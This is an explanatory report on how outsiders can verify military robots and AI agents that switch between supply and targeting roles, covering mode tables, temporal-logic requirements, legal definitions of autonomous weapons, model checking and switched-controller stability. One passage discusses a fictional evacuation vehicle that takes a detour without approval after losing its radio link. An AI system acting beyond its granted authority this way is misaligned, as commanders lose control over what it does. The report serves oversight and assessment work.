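# Verifying autonomous military systems that change role between supply and targeting

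## Systems that change role, and the outsiders who assess them

A small wheeled robot can carry ammunition to an infantry position in the morning and go out again in the afternoon with a heavy machine gun on its deck. Its chassis, motor and radio are the same, but its role, meaning what the army is using it for, has changed from supply to attack. The Ukrainian Ravlyk, which can work this way, began as a logistics vehicle with a declared load of 200 kg. Militarnyi reported in *Ukrainian Ravlyk Ground Drone Equipped With Large-Caliber Machine Gun* that the company DevDroid had fitted it with a 12.7 mm gun module that lets a remote operator hit targets up to a kilometre away. Supply is still the usual work of such machines. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that Ukrainian ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions by 20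 August 2026, and that combat made up 2 percent of their tasks in one brigade.

A system that changes role is difficult for an external assessor, meaning anyone who checks a system without belonging to the team that builds it. The assessor must find out how the system behaves in each role and whether it can switch roles when it should not. Good evidence on one point may be useless on another. For example, an assessor cannot learn from months of supply runs how often the gun camera mistakes a farmer for a soldier.

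### Three ways a role changes

The simplest way to change a system's role is to swap its payload. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) reported that Ukrainian engineers mount machine guns on transition brackets, which allow quick weapon changes without altering the platform's body. An assessor standing beside the vehicle can see a mounted gun, and it is often visible in a photograph. A bare deck is harder to interpret because the gun may be stored nearby. In that case, brackets and spare connectors are the best clue.

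A manufacturer's records are a poor substitute for inspecting the vehicle. Tencore, which builds the TERMIT carrier, told the defence publisher Janes that it had delivered more than 4,000 ground vehicles. Its co-founder added that the company sometimes sees videos of its platform with a different weapon station from the one it delivered, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*. A change of role can also affect how the vehicle is controlled. The Zmiy Droid 12.7, another supply platform converted to carry a gun, has a control module that lets one operator drive the vehicle and operate the gun at the same time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. An assessor would therefore need to examine that module as well as the gun.

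A software setting can also change a system's role. The Ravlyk's cameras serve both navigation and target detection, so it could switch from looking for ruts to looking for soldiers without any change to its hardware. DevDroid's Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a machine gun, has two detection modes, one that flags any movement in view and one that looks for enemy soldiers, according to BGR's *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots* (2026). The robot looks the same from outside in both modes. To know which is active, an assessor needs access to the operator's screen, the software, or a log of every change that the assessor has some reason to trust. Developers can also add modes after an assessment. DevDroid, for example, has added AI-assisted target detection to its ground robots, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

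A general-purpose agent may have no distinct switch between supply and targeting. An agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and memory. An officer might ask it for a convoy schedule and then, in the same window, for a ranked list of targets. Command software is already moving this way. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a language model from the American company Scale AI, as demonstrated for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. The model and the screen stay the same from one task to the next, but the wording of the request changes and, if the designers have taken care, so do the data and tools the agent may access. An assessor therefore needs the record of requests and the table of permissions, because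 very little else would show a change of role.

### Modes, and the words for checking them

A mode is a named operating state that fixes what the system may do and which functions are active. A transition is a change from one mode to another. For the robot in the opening scene, a "carriage" mode might allow driving but keep the gun unpowered, while an "engagement" mode powers the gun. The mode boundary is the set of written conditions that separate the two modes, including what must be true before a transition. For example, the conditions might require that an authorised operator has confirmed the transition and that no wounded soldier is on board.

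A system's role can change while its software mode stays the same. If a crew fills a supply robot with explosives and drives it at a bunker, the robot becomes a weapon, but its software stays in carriage mode throughout. Even a flawless check of the mode boundary would miss this change. Soldiers have always improvised in this way, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns testers to expect uses that the designers never intended.

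A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier or a language model. Engineers write a conventional system's decision logic by hand, whereas a learned system takes its logic from patterns in the training data, as the Department of Defense explains in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), its rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems. The Ravlyk's successors may contain a line of code that keeps the gun unpowered in carriage mode, which an outside assessor can read, but a learned classifier has no comparable line that sets out what a soldier looks like. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different models, so a test result applies only to the particular trained version tested.

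Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system meets its written specification. In arms control, the word means checking that a state keeps its commitments. The two checks can have opposite results for the same machine. For example, a test report may show that a robot enters engagement mode exactly as specified. The robot then passes the engineer's check, but the report is also evidence of a breach if the robot's government has promised not to arm such robots.

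Validation means checking that the specification and the system suit the real use. Suppose the specification requires two confirmations before the gun receives power. Testers verify this by trying to power the gun with only one. To validate it, they would have to watch tired operators under fire, who may well give both confirmations by reflex. Certification is an authority's formal statement that a defined version of a system meets defined requirements. A software update produces a different version, which the old certificate does not cover.

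### Remote control and autonomy

Under remote control, a person drives the machine and aims and fires its weapon over a link. An autonomous machine performs a delegated task without outside control. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense distinguishes autonomy from artificial intelligence, which is only one means of achieving it. A robot can drive autonomously using a hand-coded program with no learned components. The Droid TW 12.7 uses a learned detector to pick out soldiers, but its operator controls it remotely from a tablet.

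Asking whether a whole vehicle is autonomous is therefore seldom helpful. *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (UA.News, 2026) reports that soldiers of Ukraine's Lava regiment scanned a set route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model of it, then sent a ground robot nearly 20 km along it without operator intervention. They delegated the driving to the robot. For this reason, *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes that assessors examine each autonomous function separately, and also ask how the functions affect one another in the same machine.

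Many systems have settings for remote control, autonomy and degrees in between. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that waits in the air for a target and then crashes into it. Depending on the mission, it may shift between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that its AI executes. Such a shift is a transition like any other, and it can happen without anyone choosing it at the time.

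*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, using a fictional evacuation vehicle. The commander orders it to carry a wounded soldier to hospital under cover, and to come back with a recommendation if any change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7 percent. The vehicle sends its request, but the message fails in a communications dead zone, so the vehicle takes the detour without approval. The paper calls this a failsafe action at a higher level of autonomy. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves it.

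Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. An assessor might object, because losing the radio link, which an enemy can cause by jamming, left the machine with more freedom than its commander had given it. In the story, the army had trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for such missions months earlier. How much an assessor can rely on that certificate for the blocked track depends on whether anyone cut the link during the evaluation.

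### Why approval for one role does not carry over

Suppose a test office has approved a robot for carrying supplies, and a brigade then mounts a gun on it. Only some of the approval still holds, even though most of the machine is unchanged. Evidence on battery life or waterproofing keeps much of its value, but even that needs to be rechecked because of the gun's weight and recoil.

When a system changes role, the consequences of its errors change too. A supply robot needs a component that recognises people in the camera image so that it doesn't run anyone over. Its makers will sensibly set that component to report a person on slight evidence, because a false alarm means only a short halt. If the same component is connected to a gun with the same setting, every false alarm is a candidate target. A good score in the supply trials may therefore be a reason for worry. Targeting also requires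 abilities that supply trials don't test, such as recognising that a person is wounded or surrendering, which Conn and colleagues put on their list for testers. They also caution that unarmed military systems can cause deaths, so approval for the supply role requires careful assessment too.

A change of role also changes the operating envelope, the range of places, conditions and tasks for which people have specified and assessed a system. The Lava regiment's robot drove a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand, but enemy soldiers do not keep to scanned routes, and they disguise themselves. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon that its makers train on many landscapes but validate only in temperate Europe. It may then perform badly in the tropics, partly because repeated tuning has fitted it to the validation environment. If a new environment can degrade a system's performance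 even when its role stays the same, results from supply runs are weak evidence that a system will perform well in a targeting role.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether their forces can use a new or changed weapon lawfully. This weapons review would not ordinarily cover a cargo robot with no weapon. Similarly, American Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons does not apply to unarmed platforms, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026). The protocol also protects medical transport, but only while an army assigns it exclusively to that work, so a vehicle that alternates between evacuating the wounded and providing fire support gains and loses this legal status as it changes roles. The makers of a newer Ravlyk ground drone intend it for both roles, Militarnyi reported in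 *Ukrainian Ravlyk Ground Drone Gains Grenade Launcher and Heavy Machine Gun* (2025).

Conn and colleagues suggest that developers keep a record of every autonomous capability and its intended uses, and update it whenever those uses change. The idea is sound, but it depends on the developer learning of the change, and Tencore learned of some changes by watching videos.

### The assessors, from near to far

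The assessors closest to the developer usually see the most and have the least independence. The closest is a state's own test office, which answers to the same ministry as the buyers but has no part in building the system. In the United States, *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Alexander, 2023) describes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation as the senior adviser to the Secretary of Defense on operational testing. Such an office can normally test the vehicle and read the developer's test data. Under *DoD Manual 5000.101*, American testers also keep an independent set of test data that has no items in common with the developer's sets, and they do not share it with the developer. They assess whether troops can carry out the mission with the system in realistic conditions.

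Two limits are already visible. The manual that the Department of Defense issued in December 2024 excluded generative AI, which includes language models, until test procedures for it mature, so it does not cover most agents. The second is the number of systems to assess. By BGR's count, Ukraine has about 550 models of ground robot from 270 makers, and an office that spent one week on each model would need more than ten years.

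Legal reviewers are usually lawyers in the ministry or the armed forces. They work mainly from files containing a description of the design, test reports and a statement of the intended use. They must decide whether the law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Their decision can only be as reliable as the statement of intended use, and if the file describes a supply vehicle, they may never receive it.

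A parliamentary auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office, works for the legislature. Auditors can ask for contracts, budgets and test records and can interview officials, subject to secrecy rules, but they don't usually run their own trials. They check whether the ministry followed its rules and spent the money properly. For a system that changes role, the useful audit question is whether anyone repeated the tests after a gun was fitted.

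Third-party certifiers come from outside government, and their access depends on a contract. The contract may cover design documents and perhaps source code, but is less likely to cover the combat footage used to train a learned detector. Certifiers assess only whether a defined version of a system meets a defined standard. If the standard has no clause on transitions between supply and targeting, a certifier can honestly certify a system whose transitions nobody has examined.

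A foreign inspector has the least access of these outsiders, limited to what a treaty or a host government allows. This may be a short visit to declared sites, with sensitive equipment covered. The inspector must judge whether the state is keeping its commitments, which is verification in the arms-control sense. Inspectors can count guns on vehicles but not software modes, and few governments would let a rival study their targeting software. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, but the Congressional Research Service finds no agreed definition of them in use in international forums, so commitments on these weapons still lack a foundation.

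## Specifying the modes and the boundaries between them

An assessor needs a written statement of what a system may do before checking whether the system complies. For a system that changes role, the statement must describe each mode and list the transitions between modes. An invented example is a tracked carrier with a stretcher rack, a camera on a mast and a remotely operated machine gun. Its six modes are Haul, Evacuate, Observe, Track, Engage and Safe.

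### Six modes and fourteen transitions

| Mode | Permitted functions | Active sensors | Who may command it | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul | Drive an approved route with cargo | Driving cameras, laser scanner, satellite positioning | Supply operator | Finish the approved route, then stop |
| Evacuate | Drive a casualty to a named aid post | As in Haul, plus a patient monitor | Medical operator | Continue to the aid post, with detours only up to a preset limit |
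| Observe | Search a set area and record images | As in Haul, plus the mast camera | Scout operator | Stop recording and enter Safe after 60 seconds |
| Track | Keep the camera on one object and measure its position | As in Observe, plus a laser rangefinder | Weapon operator | Drop the object and enter Safe after 10 seconds |
| Engage | Aim and fire at the tracked object | As in Track, plus the gun sight | Weapon operator, with a commander's authorisation | Cease fire and enter Safe within 2 seconds |
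| Safe | Stand still and report position | Positioning and self-test | Any operator may order it, but only the supply operator may end it | Stay in Safe |

The vehicle has one learned component, a detector that picks out people and objects in camera images. In Haul and Evacuate, it is used only to make the vehicle brake. In Observe, Track and Engage, it also compares objects with stored target profiles, such as the outline of a particular type of truck. The software can pick the best match and fire at it unaided, but in the approved configuration a setting called the confirmation flag makes it wait until the weapon operator has chosen the object and confirmed the shot.

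The response to a lost link has to suit the mode. In Engage, stopping is the cautious choice because it prevents the gun from firing. In Evacuate, stopping could leave a wounded soldier bleeding on a track, so the vehicle keeps driving, and the designers must specify how much freedom it has without the link. A preset limit on detours would settle in advance cases like the unapproved detour in the story by Hepworth and colleagues, and an assessor could test the limit by cutting the link. Stopping in Engage also lets an enemy with a jammer disable the gun. The designers accept this because otherwise the gun could fire with nobody in contact with it.

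Each of the six modes could in principle lead to any of the other five, which gives 30 transitions. The designers allow 14 and forbid 16.

| From / to | Haul | Evacuate | Observe | Track | Engage | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul | – | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Evacuate | Allowed | – | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Observe | Allowed | Forbidden | – | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
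| Track | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | – | Allowed | Allowed |
| Engage | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | – | Allowed |
| Safe | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | – |

The vehicle may still be able to reach a mode indirectly when the direct transition is forbidden. It cannot go straight from Evacuate to Engage, but it can get there in four steps through Haul, Observe and Track. Returning from Engage to Haul takes two steps, through Safe. An assessor should therefore trace whole routes through the table and check what the vehicle must do, and who must agree, along each one.

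### Three requirements in temporal logic

Requirements written in ordinary sentences can be ambiguous about timing, so engineers often restate them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the formulas below, G means "at every moment", X means "at the next step" and F means "at some moment from now on". The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right".

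The open-circuit rule is that the firing circuit is always open, so that no current can reach the gun, in Haul and Evacuate:

`G( (Haul ∨ Evacuate) → CircuitOpen )`

The entry rule is that the vehicle enters Engage only from Track and only with a valid authorisation. In the formula, a vehicle that is outside Engage now and inside it at the next step must be in Track and authorised now:

`G( (¬Engage ∧ X Engage) → (Track ∧ Authorised) )`

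The link rule is that if the radio link fails in Engage, the vehicle reaches Safe within two seconds:

`G( (Engage ∧ LinkLost) → F≤2s Safe )`

Because the rule has a two-second limit, a three-second log can be enough for an outsider to establish a breach. If the rule required only that the vehicle reach Safe eventually, an outsider could never establish a breach from a log, because the vehicle might still have complied after the log ended.

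To write the formulas, the designers must also define their terms, such as how many missed radio messages count as a lost link and what "Haul" refers to. If "Haul" means the value stored in the vehicle's computer, a fault could change that value to Engage while the operator's screen still showed Haul. The circuit could then close without breaking the open-circuit rule. The specification must therefore also require the screen and the computer to agree. Engineers can give such formulas to a model checker, a program that searches every possible sequence of modes for a breach.

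### Guards, delays and expiry

A guard is the condition that must hold before the vehicle makes a particular transition. For the transition from Track to Engage, the weapon operator must have requested it, the commander's authorisation must be current and the stretcher rack must be empty. The guard depends on sensors, so if mud jams the rack's weight sensor, the vehicle may register the rack as empty while a wounded soldier is on it.

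Transitions to Safe have no guard, because any condition could fail just when someone needs the vehicle to stop. The drawback is that an intruder on the control network can also stop the vehicle.

A minimum dwell time is the shortest period that the vehicle must spend in a mode before leaving it for any mode except Safe. Suppose the designers set 60 seconds for Haul, 30 for Observe and 10 for Track, with no minimum elsewhere. A vehicle that leaves Evacuate then needs at least 100 seconds to reach Engage. The delay stops a noisy sensor from switching the vehicle back and forth between modes, and it gives people time to notice an unexpected change. But crews under fire will resent the delay, and they can avoid it by leaving the vehicle in Track all day, so Track also needs a maximum stay.

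An authorisation also needs an expiry time, or a commander's permission given at dawn to fire at a truck could still be in force at noon, when a different truck is on the road. In the example, an authorisation covers one tracked object and lapses after 120 seconds. The entry rule alone would not enforce this limit because it applies only when the vehicle enters Engage, so a vehicle could enter one second before the authorisation lapsed and stay there for an hour. The designers must therefore add a rule that the vehicle opens the firing circuit and returns to Track when the authorisation expires. The timer should count elapsed seconds on board, since an enemy could set back a satellite-based clock by faking the signals.

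An approval that expires quickly suits a gun better than a weapon with a long flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the original approval still allows the swarm to hunt them one by one. A two-minute limit on the approval would settle the question, but it would also rule out the mission.

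### A plug in the circuit, or a flag in the software

A software flag is a stored value that a program checks before acting, whereas a hardware interlock physically prevents the action, whatever the program does. The six-mode vehicle has an arming plug, a metal link that a soldier must insert by hand to complete the firing circuit. The guard on the transition from Haul to Evacuate requires the plug to be out. Meeting this condition takes little time because the soldiers loading the casualty are already beside the vehicle.

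The open-circuit rule therefore holds in Evacuate even if the software fails completely. In Haul, the crew may leave the plug in so that the vehicle can fight later on the same trip, and the rule then depends on a relay that the software controls. An inspector can check the plug by looking into its socket. To check the relay, an assessor must read the code, confirm that the vehicle is running it, and make sure that the relay's contacts have not welded shut. The evidence that the rule is met is much stronger in Evacuate than in Haul.

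The confirmation flag has no physical backing. Some fielded weapons may resemble the example in this respect. According to Just Security, the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out the entire mission cycle by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still decide whether to engage each target. Just Security attributes this restraint to system design and standard operating procedure. An assessor would want to know how much each contributes. A commander can change a procedure by issuing an order, and a developer can clear a flag with a software update, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

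### When images cross the boundary

Suppose the vehicle drives past a wood in Haul mode. Its driving cameras record the trip because the developers want pictures of mud and ditches to improve its steering. At the depot, the vehicle uploads the recording to a brigade server, where a learned classifier detects the outline of a howitzer under netting. An analyst confirms the detection and adds the howitzer to a target list, and another unit destroys it. The vehicle helped to find a target even though its log shows only Haul mode, it broke none of the three requirements, and its gun never had power.

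Armies already combine images from many sources in this way. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes the American Project Maven, which applies computer vision to video, satellite images and other intelligence to detect and track objects. A supply vehicle's camera could easily become another source, but its images might be poor evidence. If the classifier's makers tested it only on pictures from a high mast, nobody knows how often it errs on pictures taken at knee height from a bouncing vehicle.

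The three formulas above cannot rule out this kind of crossing, because each applies to a single run, and checking for information flow requires comparing two. Suppose two supply runs are identical except that a howitzer stands in the wood during one of them. If the target list afterwards differs between the two runs, information has crossed the boundary. Computer scientists use the term noninterference for the requirement that this never happens. To test it, an assessor needs access to the server and the target list as well as the vehicle.

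Full noninterference is a sensible requirement for Evacuate, given the legal conditions on protecting medical transport, but it is unrealistic for Haul. A supply operator who sees a howitzer on the screen will report it, as any commander would expect. A more practical rule is to label each image with the mode, time and place of capture, and to keep those labels attached to any target-list entry that relies on the image. An auditor could then count how many targets came from supply-run images. But labels are easy to lose, for instance when an analyst takes a screenshot. Deleting the driving images after each trip is more reliable, but it deprives the developers of training data.

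### Where targeting begins

In the howitzer case, whether the vehicle took part in targeting depends on where targeting begins. Sari, a professor of international law, argues that selecting a target has many stages. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, political leaders first approve the kinds of target that staff may consider. Staff then find and describe possible targets, check the intelligence, and review whether an attack on each would be lawful. Commanders rank the approved targets. Just before attacking, the operators confirm that the object is the one on the list. For targets that appear without warning, forces compress this work into a sequence that begins with "find, fix, track".

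On this account, the picture of the howitzer belongs to an early stage of target selection, even though the vehicle was in Haul. Observe is meant for that same stage, and Track belongs nearer the end. The legal review and the ranking take place at headquarters, so they are not in the vehicle's mode table, and an assessor who examined only the vehicle would miss them.

In Sari's view, the vehicle's pictures would still not make it an autonomous weapon. He separates weapon systems, which apply force directly, from decision-support systems, whose output reaches a weapon only through at least one human decision. For weapons, he asks which selection tasks people complete before they activate the system and which they leave to the machine. The machine only delivers the force if people have already chosen the particular object, but if they have chosen only a category, it must find and select a target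 within it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored library of hostile ones and dives on a match.

The six-mode vehicle can work in either way. The weapon operator chooses the object when the confirmation flag is on. With the flag off, a commander could authorise fire at any truck of a certain type within a marked square, and the vehicle would choose the truck. That authorisation would need different wording from the one in the example, which covers a single tracked object.

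The difference has legal consequences. Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. A commander can decide in advance that a type of military truck is a lawful target, but nobody can confirm in advance that an object the camera finds ten minutes later is such a truck. In Sari's view, the commander therefore cannot complete the duty when activating the system, and the machine must carry out part of it.

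The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees, holding that people must make the legal determinations and cannot delegate them to machines. Users must therefore be satisfied, when they activate a system, that every possible strike will be lawful, which is feasible only within strict limits on target type, area and duration. Sari replies that this would make every weapon that selects its own targets unlawful, a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not draw. His reply exposes a tension in the ICRC's position, but the ICRC's limits are easier for outsiders to check. An assessor can read the area and duration in an authorisation and test whether the vehicle stays within them, whereas it is much harder to check whether a learned detector confirms a target as reliably as the law requires. Sari, too, would allow delegation only where the operator can anticipate how the system will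 do the task and account for it afterwards.

### The dispute over "select" and "engage"

A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has spent years on the wording that separates autonomous weapons from other weapons. Its draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Delegates broadly accept that "engage" means attacking the target, but they have argued far more about how many of the earlier steps "select" includes. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues of one week in 2025.

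The chair had removed "identify" in May 2025 on the understanding that selecting a target includes identifying it. Many delegations supported the shorter wording because it left fewer loopholes. Others thought it blurred the line between autonomous weapons and existing ones, and the word returned in December. Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in these debates, from detecting that something is there to legally classifying it as a military objective. In the weakest sense, the six-mode vehicle identifies a person whenever it brakes for one, even in Haul mode.

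Delegations also disagreed about whether a system must perform all the listed functions by itself or only some of them. If it must perform them all, a state could escape the definition by having a person approve, without really checking, every target the machine proposes. If some are enough, the definition might cover homing missiles that armies already use lawfully. Sari would return to "select and engage", with "select" also covering identification, and argues that this would deal with nominal approval. It may not do so entirely, because the later drafts exclude a system when the people conducting an attack determine the specific target. A tired operator who accepts every box the detector draws on the screen has, at least formally, determined each target.

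The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of a later meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the characterisation depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose its makers designed it for. He added that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. The exclusion does not apply if they name only a class of targets and let the system choose within it.

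The six-mode vehicle is capable of choosing targets and firing unaided even while it carries water in Haul, because only a software flag prevents it. On the chair's reading, that capability brings it within the characterisation. But when the flag is on and the operator picks out one truck, the exclusion for specific targets seems to apply. The chair's explanation does not settle whether a flag, or even a missing arming plug, removes a capability. Keeping the plug at the depot would make a stronger case than a flag that the capability is gone, but a soldier can refit the plug in seconds. Just Security instead treats a weapon as autonomous only if it can act alone and its users choose to let it.

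### One vehicle under four tests

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose stricter oversight for military systems that meet two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to function, in a way that creates risks specific to AI, such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one capability that depends on machine learning must contribute, with some degree of autonomy, to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force. The criteria apply whether or not a human oversees the system.

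The six-mode vehicle meets both criteria whether the confirmation flag is on or off, because its learned detector helps the operator find targets. If engineers replaced that detector with hand-written rules for matching heat signatures, the vehicle would no longer meet them, even if it fired entirely by itself. This exclusion is deliberate, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard older weapons such as the Harpy as predictable and subject to earlier rules. Their criteria also cover the classifier that found the howitzer, but do not specify whether the vehicle that took the picture belongs to the same system as the server, so an assessor would have to decide where the system ends.

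A fixed definition may be the wrong goal. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) proposes a short base definition, to which people add terms for a particular purpose. The base definition covers machine-based weapon systems that, if working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The added terms include the level of autonomy, which functions are autonomous and whether the targets are people or objects. A lawyer and a test engineer could use different versions for the same vehicle.

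Lundgren and Wood reject definitions that depend on the purpose of a particular deployment. Their example is missile-armed drones that users send out only for reconnaissance and then switch to a strike mode during the mission. They consider the drones autonomous weapons throughout. By the same reasoning, the six-mode vehicle would remain an autonomous weapon system in Haul, with the flag on, and even with a broken gun motor, because its designers built it to be able to choose targets and fire unaided.

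Lundgren and Wood's scheme suits a mode table well because an assessor can list the autonomous functions separately for each mode. But their list of functions replaces the words "identify, select, and engage targets" in the base definition, so an armed vehicle whose only autonomous function is driving could satisfy the refined definition of an autonomous weapon system without satisfying the base definition. Anyone who uses the scheme should keep the base requirement and add the list to it.

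The table applies the four approaches to three versions of the vehicle and to an unarmed sister vehicle that only hauls supplies.

| Version | United Nations characterisation | Sari | Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Lundgren and Wood, base definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag on: the operator chooses and confirms each target | Disputed | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Flag off: the vehicle chooses, using its learned detector | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
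| Flag off: the vehicle chooses, using hand-written rules | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |
| Unarmed sister vehicle: a learned classifier turns its images into target suggestions | Outside | Outside, though it contributes to target selection | Inside, if the server counts as part of the system | Outside |

The approaches agree only on the version that chooses targets with a learned detector. Their disagreement over the approved version, with the flag on, could matter most in practice. If two ministries each owned a hundred of these vehicles, one could apply Sari's test and report no autonomous weapons in use, while the other could apply Lundgren and Wood's base definition and report a hundred.

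## Proof and run-time monitors

Unlike a test, which covers only the cases tried, a proof can cover every case if engineers can describe the system exactly enough for mathematics to apply. They can do this for the six-mode vehicle's mode logic, which is small, but only partly for its motion and hardly at all for its learned detector. Where proof isn't possible, engineers can add a run-time monitor, a simple, separately checked component that watches the system in use and blocks or replaces forbidden actions.

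### Checking all 96 states

Suppose the mode logic depends on four yes/no conditions: whether the weapon is fitted, the radio link is up, the commander's authorisation is valid and a person is aboard. They have 16 combinations, so the six modes give 96 states. In one step the vehicle can stay in its mode or make one of the 14 allowed transitions, while any of the conditions may change. That gives at most 5,120 steps, some of which the guards rule out. A model checker begins with the starting state and repeatedly adds every state the vehicle can reach in one step from those already found, until there are no new ones. The search takes less than a second on an ordinary laptop.

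The designers might want to prove that the vehicle is never in Engage with a person aboard:

`G( PersonAboard → ¬Engage )`

The model checker finds a four-step breach of the property, even though the guard on the transition from Track to Engage requires an empty stretcher rack.

| Step | Mode | Weapon fitted | Link up | Authorisation valid | Person aboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
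| 1 | Haul | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Observe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Track | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Engage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At step 3 the rack is empty and the authorisation is valid, so the guard lets the vehicle enter Engage. As the vehicle enters Engage, soldiers lift a casualty onto the rack. The guard applies only on entry, and the specification has no rule for somebody getting on afterwards. A tester might never have tried this, since few people would think to load a stretcher onto a vehicle that is about to fire.

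The designers cannot simply forbid it, because the software does not control where soldiers put a casualty. They can add a rule that sends the vehicle to Safe at the next step, and then prove a weaker property:

`G( (Engage ∧ PersonAboard) → X Safe )`

If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the gun can be live next to a casualty for that long. A switch under the rack that breaks the firing circuit directly would be faster.

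This kind of proof suits an external assessor, because anyone with the mode table and the guards can repeat the search without a firing range or the developer's help. However, it applies only to a model of the vehicle. In the model, "person aboard" is true exactly when someone is aboard, but the real vehicle has only a weight sensor to detect this. If the assessor adds the sensor's reading as a fifth condition, the model has 192 states, and the checker soon finds a run in which the sensor reads "empty" with a casualty on the rack. To restore the proof, the designers have to assume that the sensor works, which gives the assessor a specific assumption to test. The assessor must also establish that the software on the vehicle follows the model.

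Models grow quickly as designers add detail. Adding an authorisation timer that counts from 0 to 120 seconds and a dwell timer that counts from 0 to 60 gives the vehicle about 709,000 states, which is still easy to search. Five interdependent vehicles with 96 states each have about 8 billion joint states, and each further vehicle multiplies that number by 96. Engineers can search large models without listing every state, but for a swarm they usually have to simplify the model first. An outsider then has to check the simplification as well.

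### Two stable controllers that fail together

A model checker that works on the mode logic treats each mode as a label and does not cover how the vehicle steers in Haul or how the gun mount swings in Track. Control engineers study such motion separately, usually by proving that a controller is stable, meaning that it brings any error back towards zero. The whole vehicle can be unstable even if every mode has a stable controller, as a well-known example by the control theorist Michael Branicky shows.

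Let x and y be two errors that a controller should remove, and let x′ and y′ be the rates at which they change. Controller A has the matrix [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and controller B has the matrix [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]. Written out, they are:

`A:  x′ = −0.1x + y      y′ = −10x − 0.1y`

`B:  x′ = −0.1x + 10y    y′ = −x − 0.1y`

When either controller runs alone, the errors spiral in toward zero. Each turn takes about two seconds and reduces the error by 18 percent. Controller A's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, and controller B's has the reverse proportions.

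If the system uses B whenever x and y have the same sign and A whenever they have opposite signs, the error grows. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, B moves the error along its wide curve to about x = 3, where y changes sign and A takes over. A then moves it along its tall curve to about y = −9, B takes it to x = −27, and A takes it to y = 82. Either controller alone would have cut the error to 0.82 in the two seconds this takes. Lecture slides from TU Delft use the same pair with every entry multiplied by ten, which only makes everything happen ten times faster. If the engineers swap the two controllers, the error shrinks by about 70 percent every quarter turn. An assessor who had examined each controller separately could not tell which arrangement shrinks the error and which makes it grow.

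*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a condition that rules out such growth. Engineers choose a measure of error for each mode that falls while the mode is active. Whenever the system returns to a mode, that mode's measure must be lower than it was when the system last left. For controller A, the measure could be 10x² + y². In the example, it is about 90 times higher when A resumes than when A stopped, so the pair fails the condition.

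The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, a lower limit on the time between switches, which Branicky's paper also covers. In this example, staying with either controller can multiply the error by at most 3.2, while the steady decay reduces it by nearly 10 percent a second. After about 11.5 seconds the decay outweighs the worst possible growth, so a minimum stay of 12 seconds guarantees that the errors die away, however the system switches.

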